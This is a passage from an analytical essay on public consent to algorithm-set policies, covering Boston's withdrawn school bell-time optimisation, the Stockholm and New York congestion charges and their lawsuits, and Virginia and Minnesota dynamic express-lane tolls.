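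Parents posted a petition the night the schedule came out, and it eventually gathered more than 8,000 signatures. At the next School Committee meeting, more than 80 people signed up to complain. *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) reports that Michelle Wu, then president of the City Council, threatened to vote against the school budget. Superintendent Tommy Chang paused the plan on December 15, held a week of public meetings, and withdrew it on December 22. Chang wrote in a letter, reprinted in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, that the changes had disrupted family schedules more than the district intended.

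The teachers' union welcomed the withdrawal but acknowledged that it was bad news for families who wanted later high schools and for schools that would keep finishing after 4:10. Those families had a reason to protest the old schedule, but no sudden announcement had brought them together.

### Asking about goals and asking about results

Goodman argues in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* that the district asked people about their aims but gave them no chance to try the model or see their own results. Families unhappy with their results also had no individual recourse.

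The evidence supports this account of the process. The Boston Education Justice Alliance, writing in the Bay State Banner, agreed that most parents at the district's meetings had supported later high school starts, but said that nobody had asked them about earlier elementary starts. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) reports that few parents understood that later high school starts would lead to earlier elementary ones. WBUR found that the district offered unhappy families after-school programs, letters to employers and transfers, but no way to have the computer readjust a single school's start time.

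When a district consults people about goals, they tend to agree, because nearly everyone can support healthier teenagers and lower spending on buses. Disagreement appears when they see the start times proposed for particular schools. To find out whether people accept a trade-off, a district has to show them at least one schedule while the weights given to each goal can still change.

Individual recourse is harder. If the Henderson kept its 8:30 start, the program could recalculate everything else, including how many extra buses that required, and the committee could decide whether the exception was worth the money. But the committee couldn't grant an exception to all of the roughly 105 schools whose times would change, and Bertsimas and colleagues warn that piecemeal changes may mostly benefit "the most vocal and best connected schools." Appeals would need grounds, such as medical need, that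 don't depend on how many parents can attend a meeting.

Goodman also concedes that too many families might have rejected the change no matter how the district explained it. Better consultation might then have ended the plan sooner, leaving time to design another one before fall.

### Whether the protesters spoke for others

Joi Ito of the MIT Media Lab helped write an op-ed against the schedule, then reconsidered after meeting its designers. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, he recalls a photograph of the protesting parents in which nearly everyone was white, though white families made up only about 15% of the school population. He doubts that privileged families would have given up good start times voluntarily, but thinks people who understood the schedule's aims would have agreed it was better overall.

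The first point has some merit. Scharfenberg reports in *Computers Can Solve Your Problem. You May Not Like The Answer* that schools in whiter, better-off areas were more likely to have the prized start times between 8:00 and 9:00. Families at those schools had more to lose, and probably found it easier to spend an evening at a meeting. A loud protest therefore may not be representative.

However, a photograph of a crowd is weak evidence about the people who stayed home. One of the speakers WGBH quoted, Antonia Rodriguez, was a single mother of five who already couldn't afford after-school programs. The NAACP's Boston branch, the East Boston Ecumenical Community Council, and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice also objected. In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools' Proposed Bell Times*, the three groups supported later high school start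 times but argued that parents of color were more often in low-wage jobs, with less freedom to rearrange their work and less money for childcare.

The added cost of after-school care could be large. *5 questions about Boston's plan* cites a YMCA program that charged more than $700 a month for two children, a third of the income of a family of four at the poverty line. At one elementary school, after-school care cost $325 a month per child. At that price, ten months of care for 3,700 more children would cost their families about $12 million, as much as the district expected to save in a year. Some families would have needed less morning care, so the net effect is unclear. The model's cost term included the district's buses but not what parents paid for care.

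The two sides also used different figures for racial equity. Goodman cites the district's finding that about 54% of students in each major racial group would start between 8:00 and 9:00. Under the old schedule, that was the most common slot only for white students, and only 39% of them had it. The civil rights groups replied that more than two-thirds of Black and Latino elementary students, and almost 80% of Asian ones, would start before 8:00 or after 9:00. Both claims can be true because the 54% covers students of all ages, and high schools were moving into the desirable 8:00 to 9:00 slot as elementary schools moved out.

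According to WGBH, just under half of the elementary students in each group would start before 8:00. The shares would be equal, but every group would have more early starts, including the Black and Latino students who already had the most. Fewer late dismissals would offset some of this. Still, the parents' group QUEST had good reason to ask, in *BPS's Office of Equity statement on start times*, whether sharing hardship equally makes a plan good.

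Ito's second point relies on hypothetical consent, so it depends on what the informed families would have known. Ito lists aims such as getting young children home before dark, but fully informed families would also have known about the 7:15 starts, the dismissals before 2:00, and the state of the research. Chang told WBUR that abundant research supported starting elementary schools earlier, but acknowledged at the committee meeting a few days later that there was little on starts this early. Some informed families would surely have accepted the trade, especially those with teenagers. Ito mentions that deliberative polling could test this by having a representative group of residents spend several days learning about a policy and debating it. Without such a poll, neither the protests nor other families' absence from them can show what informed families would have chosen. The protesters' specific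 claims about childcare and medical needs can still be checked, however unrepresentative the protesters are.

### What a limit on change would have done

Bertsimas and colleagues write that their model can limit change by penalizing moves away from a school's current start time. Goodman reports that the district considered "minimizing overall change in the system" but gave priority to other goals. Wu proposed a stricter rule that no school's start time should shift by more than an hour from one year to the next. Adding this rule to the model would only require deleting the forbidden times from each school's list of options.

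This cap would have ruled out the two-hour shifts that caused much of the anger, but it would also have changed which elementary schools had to start earlier so that high schools could start later. Suppose a district has 30 schools and enough buses to serve ten at a time. Ten high schools start at 7:30, ten elementary schools at 8:30 and ten more elementary schools at 9:30. Without a cap, the high schools could swap times with the 9:30 schools, which would end the late dismissals for those younger children but make them start two hours earlier. With a one-hour cap, the high schools could swap only with the 8:30 schools. No school would move by more than an hour, but the 9:30 schools would still finish late and the 8:30 schools would lose the best start time.

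In Boston, the schools with the best times often had the most influential parents, so a cap might not have prevented a protest. Goodman argues that more stability would have meant less equity. That is likely if stability means minimizing total change, since the existing times were unequal. A cap on each school's change could either increase or reduce equity. Because Wu's limit applied year by year, a 9:30 school could still have moved to 7:30 over two years. Families would have had more time to arrange childcare but would have had to arrange it twice.

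The district could also have spent some of its savings on extra buses, which could have let more schools stay near their old start times. Cutting the first 50 buses saved about $100,000 each, so $12 million a year would pay for roughly 120. It's hard to tell how much disruption those buses would have prevented, because the trade-off curve that Bertsimas and colleagues published compares the number of buses with families' preferences, not with disruption.

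Explanations of the failure still differ. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* attributes it to the size of the changes, while *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026), a paper on AI agents that help people explore an optimizer's options, attributes it to people feeling excluded. San Francisco later addressed both problems. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, by Delarue, Martin and Zhen Lian, describes how the city changed the schedules of all 133 of its schools in 2021 and saved more than $5 million a year. According to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), officials could explore thousands of schedules and see how each would affect costs, preferences and existing routines. In a survey of nearly 28,000 elementary school families and staff, a majority approved of the changes.

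This is encouraging evidence for consulting people on results. But San Francisco made disruption visible when it opened up the model, so its success can't show which mattered more. The new schedule also took effect as students returned from pandemic closures, when many families had no settled routine to disrupt.

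## Congestion charges in Stockholm and New York

Stockholm charged drivers to enter the inner city for seven months in 2006, stopped, and then held a referendum on whether to bring the charge back. New York's legislature authorized a toll for Manhattan in 2019, and the state began charging on January 5, 2025, without a referendum. Both cities publish their prices, so drivers know what a trip will cost before they leave home. Most people in both cities opposed the charge beforehand, but support grew once it was in place. Whether that later support makes up for the earlier lack of consent depends on why people changed their minds.

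### The Stockholm trial

From January 3 to July 31, 2006, Stockholm charged drivers 10, 15 or 20 kronor each time they crossed a ring of cameras around the inner city, up to 60 kronor a day. The charge applied on weekdays from 6:30 a.m. to 6:30 p.m. and was highest at rush hour. Traffic across the ring fell by about 22% from the year before, and most of the lost traffic returned when the charge ended. This is good evidence that the charge caused the drop, rather than the extra buses that were part of the trial, because the buses had started months earlier and kept running after July.

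Before the 2002 election, Stockholm's Social Democrats pledged not to introduce a congestion charge. They broke that pledge because their national party needed the Greens' support to govern after the election, and the Greens wanted a full-scale trial. Swedish law treats the charge as a tax, so the national parliament had to pass it, which it did in 2004. Every step was lawful, but people who had relied on the pledge when they voted had a fair complaint.

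On September 17, 2006, residents of the City of Stockholm voted on whether to bring back the congestion charge, and 53% of those who chose a side said yes. Fourteen suburban municipalities held their own votes, in which about 60% said no. All the votes were advisory. The combined result was narrowly against the charge, but the suburban votes were probably not typical of the region, since councils that disliked the charge were more likely to hold one. A new national government, elected the same day, followed the city's result and restarted the charge in August 2007, but directed the revenue to roads.

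*The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025) reports that 36% of Stockholm residents supported the city's congestion charge before it launched and 66% supported it a year later. By 2011, support was around 70%.

### Why support rose

Many residents seem to have found the charge better than they expected. Geertje Schuitema, Linda Steg and Sonja Forward surveyed Stockholm car users before and after the trial. Drivers reported that congestion had improved more, and their own costs had risen less, than they had predicted. Something similar may have happened in New York, where only 29% of residents supported the $9 toll in December 2024. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies that found voters became more favorable to the toll after it began. One of the two attributes the change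 to people's difficulty in foreseeing how traffic would settle once everyone had reacted.

If that is the reason, the later opinion is better informed than the earlier one and deserves more weight. But it is still an opinion about results, and people may like the results of a congestion charge without thinking that officials were entitled to impose it.

People also stop objecting to things they think they can't change, and a poll would record this resignation as falling opposition. Resignation is an unlikely explanation for the result of Stockholm's referendum, because the charge had been off for seven weeks and a no vote would have kept it off. The further rise to 66% is harder to interpret, because by then the government had decided to make the charge permanent.

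Habit is a third possibility, and the best evidence for it comes from Gothenburg, Sweden, which began charging in 2013. Support rose there too, even though congestion had been fairly mild and the benefits were small. The economists Maria Börjesson, Jonas Eliasson and Carl Hamilton tested several explanations and were left mainly with status quo bias, a preference for whatever is already in place. Residents who approve for that reason might have come to approve of a quite different charge just as readily, so their approval is weak evidence in favor of this one. But the same bias would have inflated opposition before the charge, when the roads were free, so habit gives no reason to treat the first poll as residents' true opinion.

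Gothenburg also held its referendum while the charge was in effect. In September 2014, 57% voted against it, but the council kept it because the revenue was already committed to rail and road projects. A vote like that can't authorize much, since the charge would have stayed whatever the result.

Edinburgh and Manchester held referendums on proposed congestion charges in 2005 and 2008, and about three quarters of voters or more rejected a charge they had not yet paid. They might have come to support it, as people did in Stockholm, but support is known to have risen only in cities that went ahead. An official could conclude that it is better to impose a charge and ask later, though the same reasoning would excuse nearly any policy that people can get used to.

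Stockholm's trial is a better model because it had an end date fixed in advance, a published evaluation, and a vote held while the charge was off. Approval given under those conditions can authorize what the city does next, but not the seven-month trial that had already ended, for which the city had only the parliament's decision.

### New York's statute, pause and launch

The economist William Vickrey proposed pricing Manhattan's streets in the 1950s. As Cook and colleagues recount, Congress blocked one plan in 1977, the city withdrew another in 1987, and a third failed in the State Assembly in 2008. The legislature authorized a toll in the 2019 state budget, largely to pay for public transit repairs. It left the price to the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), the state agency that runs the subway, buses and two commuter railroads. The agency's board approved a toll of $15.

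In June 2024, weeks before the toll was due to start, Governor Kathy Hochul paused it indefinitely. Trotter (2026), in *How Kathy Hochul Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Congestion Pricing*, blames the political controversy that Donald Trump had stirred up around the toll. According to ABC News' *NY judge denies governor’s bid to toss lawsuits*, groups including the Riders Alliance and the Sierra Club sued, arguing that the governor had violated state law and the state constitution. A judge let the cases go forward. In November Hochul revived the toll at $9, which resolved most of the dispute.

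The episode suggests that the 2019 vote did not settle the matter. The legislature approved a toll, an appointed board chose the amount, and one elected official stopped the toll and then cut it from $15 to $9. For a commuter, that difference matters almost as much as whether there is a toll. In Sweden, parliament wrote the amounts into the law.

Drivers of passenger cars pay $9 once a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street between 5 a.m. and 9 p.m. on weekdays, or between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. on weekends. Two highways along the rivers are exempt. The price drops by 75% overnight and rises by up to half for drivers without an electronic tag. The toll for trucks and buses is $14.40 to $21.60. Taxi passengers pay 75 cents a trip and ride-hail passengers $1.50. The car toll is due to rise to $12 in 2028 and to $15, the amount Hochul rejected, in 2031.

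### What the toll did to traffic

In the first year of New York's toll, 27 million fewer vehicles entered the zone, a drop of 11%, according to figures cited in *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* (2026). That is about 74,000 fewer a day. Uebelacker (2026) reports in *Second Circuit rejects last-ditch bid to pause NYC congestion toll* that the toll raised $500 million in 2025. In November 2026 the MTA put the fall in Manhattan traffic at 15%, according to Nessen (2026) in *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC*.

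Fewer cars entering the toll zone don't guarantee faster streets. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) compares three measures of speed. The city's indicator, based on yellow taxis, fell, while the state's before-and-after figures rose. A study using Google Maps estimated that traffic in the zone was faster than it would have been without the toll. These results aren't necessarily contradictory, because streets can slow down for other reasons even if the toll keeps them from slowing down more.

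The main purpose of the Google Maps study by Cook and colleagues was to separate the toll's effect on traffic from other influences. Average weekday speeds in the zone rose 18%, from 8.2 miles per hour in the months before the launch to 9.7 in the two months after. But traffic also sped up that winter in most cities without a toll. The researchers therefore built a synthetic control, a statistical stand-in for New York made from data on other large cities, including Philadelphia, Boston and Chicago. They fitted it to match New York's speeds before January 2025. In the first two months of the toll, New York's actual speeds were 15% higher than the control's.

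The latest version of the study, from August 2026, puts the average increase in speed at 11%. Speeds were up 15% in the first four months and 10% after that, probably because some drivers returned once they noticed the faster traffic. Returning drivers can erase the whole gain from a new lane, but a toll keeps discouraging them, so speeds settled above their old level. An 11% gain raises a speed of 8.2 miles per hour to about 9.1, which is still about the pace of a slow cyclist.

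Cook and colleagues detected no effect on fine-particle pollution, spending in shops and restaurants, or the number of people visiting the zone. The pollution result is weak evidence that the air stayed the same, because in the first version of the paper the researchers had only 24 sensors inside the zone and called their estimates imprecise. *Congestion pricing is working in New York City* (Harvey, 2025) describes another study that found cleaner air across all five boroughs and the wider region. An improvement that broad would be surprising from a toll on one part of Manhattan, since much of a city's fine-particle pollution doesn't come from cars.

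*Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* disputes the method behind the results on spending and visits. A distant city is a poor comparison because its busy hours differ and its data can't show people switching from one part of New York to another. Other parts of New York are also poor comparisons because the toll affects them too. The paper chooses comparison areas based on how people move between neighborhoods, and concludes that the toll rearranged activity in the zone rather than reducing it, and did so unevenly across income groups.

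The toll also seems to have sped up ambulances. *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time* (Chikish, Colman et al., 2026) uses about 1.6 million emergency calls to compare trips just below 60th Street with trips just above it, before and after the launch. At around the same time, the fire department had told crews to take patients to the nearest hospital, which would have shortened trips across the whole city. Comparing the two sides of the boundary helps separate the toll's effect from that of the order. Total travel times fell by 63 to 70 seconds, or 5 to 6%, with little sign that the delay had moved to neighboring areas. This implies a total of around 20 minutes, which presumably includes the drive to the hospital. The estimate applies to streets near the boundary and doesn't measure lives saved. Still, a minute matters a great deal to some patients, and they didn't have to pay more than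 others to save it.

### Who pays and who gains

Opponents had predicted that drivers would avoid Manhattan and clog the roads around it. In a survey of economists before the launch, 90% expected a substantial drop in congestion inside the zone, but most were uncertain about the roads just outside.

To check, Cook and colleagues calculated what share of the drivers on each stretch of road had been passing through the zone before the toll. If half the cars on a road are going to or from the zone and the toll removes a tenth of those trips, the road should lose about 5% of its traffic. Roads where at least 80% of drivers were zone traffic, such as the approaches through the Lincoln and Holland tunnels, became 6.4% faster. Highways and main roads where the share was under 20% became 1 to 1.5% faster. The 2025 version reported that roads in the Bronx became 2.5% slower, which would have supported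 the opponents, but later drafts, with more months of data, show that traffic sped up there too.

Most drivers in the region therefore got slightly faster trips without paying, while drivers who entered the zone paid $9 for somewhat faster trips. *The Short(ish)-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, a set of slides by Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, adds up these effects for an average day, valuing everyone's time at $40 an hour.

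| Trips | Number per day | Hours saved | Average toll | Net gain per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private cars, tolled | 274,000 | 12,780 | $7.90 | −$1.7 million |
| Private cars, not tolled | 27.3 million | 89,930 | None | $3.6 million |
| Taxi and ride-hail, tolled | 319,000 | 10,300 | About $1 | $113,100 |
| Taxi and ride-hail, not tolled | 381,000 | 1,440 | None | $57,700 |

The tolled drivers save about 2.8 minutes each. That saving would be worth $7.90 only if they valued their time at $169 an hour. In another draft, Cook and colleagues put the threshold at $153. Few people value their time that highly, so most of those who pay the toll are worse off, not counting any benefit from how the revenue is spent. People who stopped driving into the zone also lost something, but less than they would have lost by paying, since otherwise they would have paid.

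Drivers as a group gain only because there are a hundred times as many untolled trips as tolled ones. The average untolled trip is about 12 seconds shorter according to the slides, and eight seconds shorter according to the draft described in Gizmodo's *Turns Out Congestion Pricing Has Been Good for Drivers in the Suburbs*. One can reasonably doubt that 12 seconds is worth 13 cents to anybody. But someone who makes thousands of trips will save hours over the years, and the average includes both trips that saved no time and trips that saved a minute or more. If such small savings don't matter, the toll has to be justified by its revenue and its benefits to people outside cars. Tolled private cars alone pay about $2.2 million a day.

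Taxi passengers did much better than private drivers because they pay much less. They break even if their time is worth $31 an hour. Ostrovsky and Yang (2025) call this difference a major shortcoming. Private cars are a minority of the traffic in the zone, so a toll that falls mainly on them misses most of the congestion, and a taxi delays the vehicles behind it about as much as any other car does. The difference also favors people who can afford to be driven around Manhattan over people who drive in from places with poor transit. Ostrovsky and Yang propose changing the scheme to fix this, and on these figures they have a strong case.

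### Whose hour counts for more

Economists usually value an hour by what a person would pay to save it. That amount depends on how much the person dislikes losing the hour and on how much a dollar matters to them:

*value of an hour* = *cost to the person of losing an hour* ÷ *worth to the person of one more dollar*.

Suppose a surgeon and a cleaner dislike sitting in traffic equally, but a dollar matters ten times as much to the cleaner. The surgeon would pay $200 to save an hour and the cleaner $20. If a $9 toll saves each of them three minutes, the surgeon gets $10 worth of time and gains $1, while the cleaner gets $1 worth and loses $8. If both can choose, the surgeon drives and the cleaner finds another way to work. The difference in their incomes determines who drives, since they dislike traffic equally.

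The same thing happens when a planner adds up benefits. A plan that saved the surgeon one minute and delayed the cleaner by nine would count as an improvement, because the surgeon's minute is worth $3.33 and the cleaner's nine are worth only $3.

Economists do the sum this way because a positive total means the winners could pay the losers enough to leave everyone better off. Here, the surgeon could pay the cleaner $3.20 and both would gain. But the total is the same if the surgeon pays nothing and the cleaner is left nine minutes worse off.

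Cook and colleagues value everyone's hour at $40, so a rich driver's time counts no more than a poor driver's. But they count the $9 charge as the same loss for every driver, regardless of income. The hourly value also affects the overall result, since private drivers as a group only break even at $21 and lose slightly at $20.

This is less of a problem in New York because most people who work in the zone, including most of those with low incomes, already arrive by transit, and the toll money goes to transit. The speed gains on untolled roads are also spread fairly evenly across richer and poorer neighborhoods. Low-paid workers who have to drive are a smaller group, but they have a serious complaint. They can get half off after their first ten trips in a month, which cuts the monthly bill for someone who drives in on 21 days by about a quarter, from $189 to $139.50. The discount would help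 more if it began with the first trip.

### The lawsuits

In February 2025, six weeks after the launch, the U.S. transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, told New York to end the toll. The toll needed federal approval, which the Biden administration had given and Duffy now wanted to withdraw. New York refused to stop charging, and the MTA sued.

On March 3, 2026, Judge Lewis Liman, a Trump appointee, ruled in a 149-page decision that the federal government had no authority to withdraw its approval of New York's congestion toll, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge rules NYC congestion pricing legal in battle with federal government* (2026). Newsday quotes Liman's remark that it was "difficult to imagine more arbitrary and capricious decision making." Liman also wrote that "the democratic process worked," which CBS News explains as a reference to the legislature's vote, the governor's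 signature and the federal approvals that followed. That remark describes how the toll was collectively authorized and is not a finding that its burdens are fair.

The federal government appealed in June. Its two main arguments are that the dispute is over a contract and so belongs in a specialized court for claims against the government, and that an agency that grants an approval has an inherent power to reconsider and revoke it (Colon, 2026, *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King*). New York's agencies answered that the government can't back out of a cooperative agreement without justification, according to Law360's *NY Urges 2nd Circ. To Stop DOT Push To End Congestion Pricing*.

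On November 18, while the appeal was pending, the same department announced $100 million in grants for reducing congestion and listed congestion pricing among the eligible projects. Two days later, the MTA's lawyer sent the announcement to the appeals court as evidence that federal priorities hadn't changed. *MTA Lawyer To Judge* (Meyer and Colon, 2026) points out that the law requires the department to let cities apply for such projects but doesn't require it to fund any, so the announcement is weaker evidence than it looks. As of November 30, 2026, the appeals court had not decided the case, and the March ruling stood.

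The appeal matters beyond New York because it concerns how easily a later government can undo an authorization. If an agency can revoke an approval whenever its priorities change, opponents of a toll have a better chance of ending it. But the MTA has borrowed billions of dollars against the toll, and nobody would lend on those terms if an election could end the revenue. Borrowing makes a toll's revenue available sooner but also makes the toll much harder to reverse, as voters in Gothenburg found.

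Suburban governments have also sued over the toll. On July 13, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled against Rockland and Orange counties, northwest of the city. Law360's *2nd Circ. Rejects Bid To End NYC's Congestion Pricing* reports that the court rejected their claims that the toll is discriminatory and unconstitutionally restricts motorists' right to travel. A federal suit by the Town of Hempstead, on Long Island, was still open in late October. Colon (2026), in *MTA Attorneys Accuse Feds Of Ethical Breach In Congestion Pricing Lawsuit*, notes that Hempstead's arguments closely resemble the counties' and that the July decision binds the judge hearing the case, so the town's prospects are poor. By Meyer and Colon's count, the MTA has successfully defended the toll in eight federal lawsuits and one in state court.

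### Commuters who have no vote

Residents of Rockland, Orange and Hempstead were outvoted, but they elect members of the legislature that passed the toll and help choose the governor who paused and revived it. A New Jersey resident who drives through the Holland Tunnel every morning cannot vote for either. Residents of Stockholm's suburbs were in between, since they elected members of the parliament that passed the tax, but the government set aside their own referendums.

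Many democratic theorists hold that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. This principle supports the New Jersey driver, but it is hard to limit. The toll changes the speed of some 27 million untolled trips a day, so the electorate would have to include most of the metropolitan area. The principle would also apply to the free road that came before the toll, since the people near the tunnel who breathe the exhaust never voted on that either.

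The city's electorate is too small to decide on the toll because it excludes New Jersey residents who drive into Manhattan, but a national electorate is too large. The federal attempt to end the toll could be presented as a remedy, since people in New Jersey vote for president. However, people in Arizona who will never drive in Manhattan vote for president too, and the presidential election was not a vote on the toll.

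Outsiders may need equal treatment more than a vote. A legislature is tempted to tax people who can't vote it out, but less so if its own voters pay the same price. New York's toll depends on the vehicle and the hour, not the driver's address, so a driver from Queens pays the same as one from Newark and can protest by voting. Drivers who have already paid at certain tunnels get a partial credit toward the toll.

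American law takes a similar approach. Under a test the Supreme Court set out in 1972, a state may charge travelers from elsewhere for using its facilities if the fee roughly reflects their use, is not excessive compared with the benefits, and does not discriminate against interstate commerce. Charging everyone the same price largely meets the first and last conditions. The second is more debatable. New Jersey drivers do get faster roads. Cook and colleagues found in the 2025 version of their study that speeds rose 3% in the two counties across the river, though their estimates for the region have generally come down since. But the toll money goes to the MTA, and most New Jersey commuters who use transit ride trains and buses that other agencies run.

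New Jersey commuters would probably benefit more from a share of the revenue than from a vote on the toll in which they would be outvoted. In *Distributional welfare impacts and compensatory transit strategies under NYC congestion pricing*, Ren, Ji and Chow (2025) model trips in New York and New Jersey to identify who loses most from the toll and how better transit could compensate them. New York could use such estimates to decide how much to spend on transit across the Hudson, even though riders who live in New Jersey can't vote in New York state elections.

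## Express-lane tolls set by algorithm every few minutes

On Interstate 66 in Northern Virginia, the toll for driving alone toward Washington at rush hour can change every six minutes and has no upper limit. Unlike a driver heading into Manhattan, a driver there cannot know the toll before leaving home. On the second day of tolling, in December 2017, it reached $40 for about nine miles.

This stretch of I-66 runs from the Beltway, Washington's ring road, to Rosslyn, across the river from the city. At rush hour, Virginia used to reserve every lane in the busier direction for carpools. The state's Commonwealth Transportation Board noted in *Authorization to Impose Tolls on I-66 Inside the Beltway* (2015) that no other interstate in the country worked that way. On December 4, 2017, the state began admitting solo drivers who paid a toll, while carpools and buses continued to travel free. The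 tolls apply on weekdays from 5:30 to 9:30 a.m. toward Washington and from 3 to 7 p.m. in the other direction.

### How the software sets the toll

David Caudill, the head of tolling at the Virginia Department of Transportation, described the system to Washingtonian (2018). Sensors along the road measure the volume and speed of traffic every four minutes. The software uses these measurements to calculate density, in vehicles per mile, and sets a new toll based on it every six minutes. Volume alone wouldn't distinguish an empty road from a jammed one, because few cars pass a sensor in either case.

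Federal law sets the target speed for these lanes. Under the U.S. Code's *HOV facilities*, a state that sells solo drivers access to carpool lanes must vary the toll to manage demand. Traffic in those lanes must average at least 45 miles per hour for 90% of the time during weekday peak hours, measured over 180 days. A state that misses this standard must submit a plan to meet it, such as by raising the toll, requiring more people per carpool or barring paying drivers.

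Drivers can check the price in an app or at the entrance. It stays fixed once they enter, according to WTOP's *How much is it?* (2017).

VDOT's formula may be more complicated, but a simple feedback rule for a toll is

new toll = old toll + *g* · (*k* − *k*<sub>target</sub>),

where *k* is the measured density, *k*<sub>target</sub> is a density at which traffic still moves fast enough, and *g* determines how strongly the toll reacts. Suppose the target is 30 vehicles per mile in each lane, *g* is 50 cents, and the toll is $10. The sensors count 1,750 vehicles an hour in each lane, moving at 50 miles per hour, so the density is 35. The toll rises by $2.50, some drivers stay away, and the next few updates might go like this:

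| Update | Density | Change | New toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | +$2.50 | $12.50 |
| 2 | 33 | +$1.50 | $14.00 |
| 3 | 31 | +$0.50 | $14.50 |
| 4 | 30 | None | $14.50 |
| 5 | 28 | −$1.00 | $13.50 |

The toll stops rising when density reaches the target, but it doesn't return to $10, because at $10 the lanes would fill up again. If drivers had ignored the increases and density had stayed at 35 for an hour, ten updates would have raised the toll to $35. Under a rule like this, the toll can reach $40 without anyone choosing that amount.

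### The first tolls and the reaction

The toll peaked at $34.50 on the first morning, $40 on the second and $23 on the third, Hughes writes in *Dynamic Tolls Reduce Congestion*. Danica Roem, who had just won a seat in the state legislature, called the toll price gouging, according to Invest Daily News' *I-66 express lanes debut with $34.50 toll, among the highest in U.S*. A VDOT spokeswoman replied that this was the first rush hour and that a typical pattern would take at least three months to emerge.

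VDOT also answered with averages in a press release that Blue Virginia reproduced, putting the average peak-hour round trip on the first day at $14.50 and reporting faster commutes than a year before. The averages were so far below the peaks partly because only a quarter of morning trips covered the whole distance, according to WTOP's *First 4 days of I-66 tolling, by the numbers*.

The peaks did not fade after three months. The toll hit $46.50 in February 2018, and Washingtonian reported a recent high of $47.50 that April. But such prices were rare. The Thomas Jefferson Institute, which defends the tolls, gives 2018 averages of $8.31 in the morning and $4.43 in the afternoon. According to Planetizen's *As Tolls Increase, Vehicle Trips Decrease on Dynamically Priced Express Lanes*, 1,065 trips cost more than $40 between July and September 2019, about one in 600 but more than three times as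 many as a year earlier. Commuters with a fixed start time at the height of rush hour presumably faced high tolls more often than the average driver.

The faster commutes did not last at the busiest times. WTOP's *I-66 usage drops as traffic slows, tolls rise* (2020) reports that traffic was slower in the middle of the old carpool hours than before tolling began, though faster during some of the hours the state had added. Carpoolers who once had the road to themselves therefore lost some time to solo drivers who now paid to use it.

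Carpooling has also become harder. Since December 5, 2022, a car has needed three people to travel free, according to TollGuru's *I-66 Express Lanes Virginia Complete Guide* (2026), so two people sharing a car now pay the toll. In July 2026, Kiser's *New I-66 Slugging Network Launching This Fall to Help Commuters Bypass Tolls* reported on plans for "slugging," a local tradition in which commuters pick up strangers to fill their cars, along the corridor. High tolls still make the news, as in Potomac Local News' *Woman says I-66 express lanes cost her more than $100 round trip* (2026), though it is unclear whether the driver used the state's lanes, the privately run ones farther west, or both.

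### When a higher toll attracts drivers

The feedback rule works only if a higher toll turns drivers away. Pricing on Minnesota's MnPASS toll lanes, which run beside free lanes on two highways around Minneapolis, is based on the same assumption. The toll changes every three minutes with traffic density in the toll lane.

Ordinary toll records can't easily show whether higher tolls deter drivers. The toll goes up when the lane is busy, so high tolls and heavy use occur together even if they do. Janson and Levinson (2014), in *HOT or Not*, therefore ran three field experiments on toll prices and analyzed two years of toll and traffic data. According to Mobility Lab, the experiments changed the relationship between traffic volume and price without drivers knowing. Drivers could see each price and refuse it, but nobody had asked them whether they wanted to be in an experiment.

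Janson and Levinson found that drivers' price elasticity, the percentage change in use for each 1% increase in price, was between 0 and 1. For almost everything people buy, it is negative. At an elasticity of 0.5, for instance, a 10% higher toll would bring in 5% more paying drivers.

A higher toll can make the express lane more attractive, probably because drivers can't see the traffic several miles ahead but know that the toll rises with congestion. They take a high toll as a sign that the free lanes are jammed. The toll therefore discourages drivers through its price while also encouraging them through the information it gives about traffic.

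Drivers had poor information about what they were buying. *Will HOT Lane Usage Decrease* (Nettler, 2013) reports that MnPASS drivers saved only one to three minutes. According to a news report reproduced in *Do HIGHER tolls mean paying customers?*, they paid $60 to $120 per hour saved, well above the usual estimates of what people's time is worth. Some may have been paying for reliability or were in a real hurry, but others probably overestimated the time they saved. Tolls can also track road conditions badly. On I-66, the toll fell from $46.50 to $34.50 in half an hour while the backup behind a crash was getting worse, according to WTOP's *I-66 tolls surge to near-record levels during Tuesday morning commute* (2018).

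This is a serious problem for a controller that relies on higher tolls to keep drivers out. In the earlier example, a density of 35 raised the toll by $2.50. If that increase draws cars in and density goes to 36, the next increase is $3, and if density then reaches 37, the next is $3.50. Each correction enlarges the error until the toll is high enough to deter drivers regardless of what they think it signals. The same problem occurs when the lanes have room to spare, because the controller lowers the toll to fill them and drivers conclude that the free lanes must be clear and stay in them.

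Better tuning wouldn't necessarily help. *Stable dynamic pricing scheme independent of lane-choice models for high-occupancy-toll lanes* (Jin, Wang and Lou, 2024) proposes a controller that stays stable without an exact model of how drivers choose between lanes. But such a controller presumably still works only if raising the toll pushes drivers in the expected direction.

The Minnesota result may apply only to low tolls. Saving one to three minutes at $1 to $2 a minute implies tolls of roughly $1 to $6. A price signal that attracts drivers at $3 probably won't at $40. On I-66, Planetizen found fewer trips as average tolls rose, though this is weaker evidence than an experiment because traffic had also slowed. One fairly cheap remedy would be to show travel times on both routes beside the price, so drivers don't have to guess.

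### Keeping traffic moving or making money

West of the Beltway, a private consortium called I-66 Express Mobility Partners runs the toll lanes. *I-66 Outside the Beltway Concession Fee Projects Annual Update* (Shropshire, 2024) lists a contract that runs to 2066 and an upfront payment of $500 million to the state. The road has two toll lanes in each direction for 22.5 miles, and the price varies with real-time traffic (VDOT, *Public-Private Transportation Act Projects*, 2025). The operator must maintain an average speed of at least 55 miles per hour, according to Gold Financial News' *Toll rates in Virginia average $6.10 on new 66 Express Lanes*.

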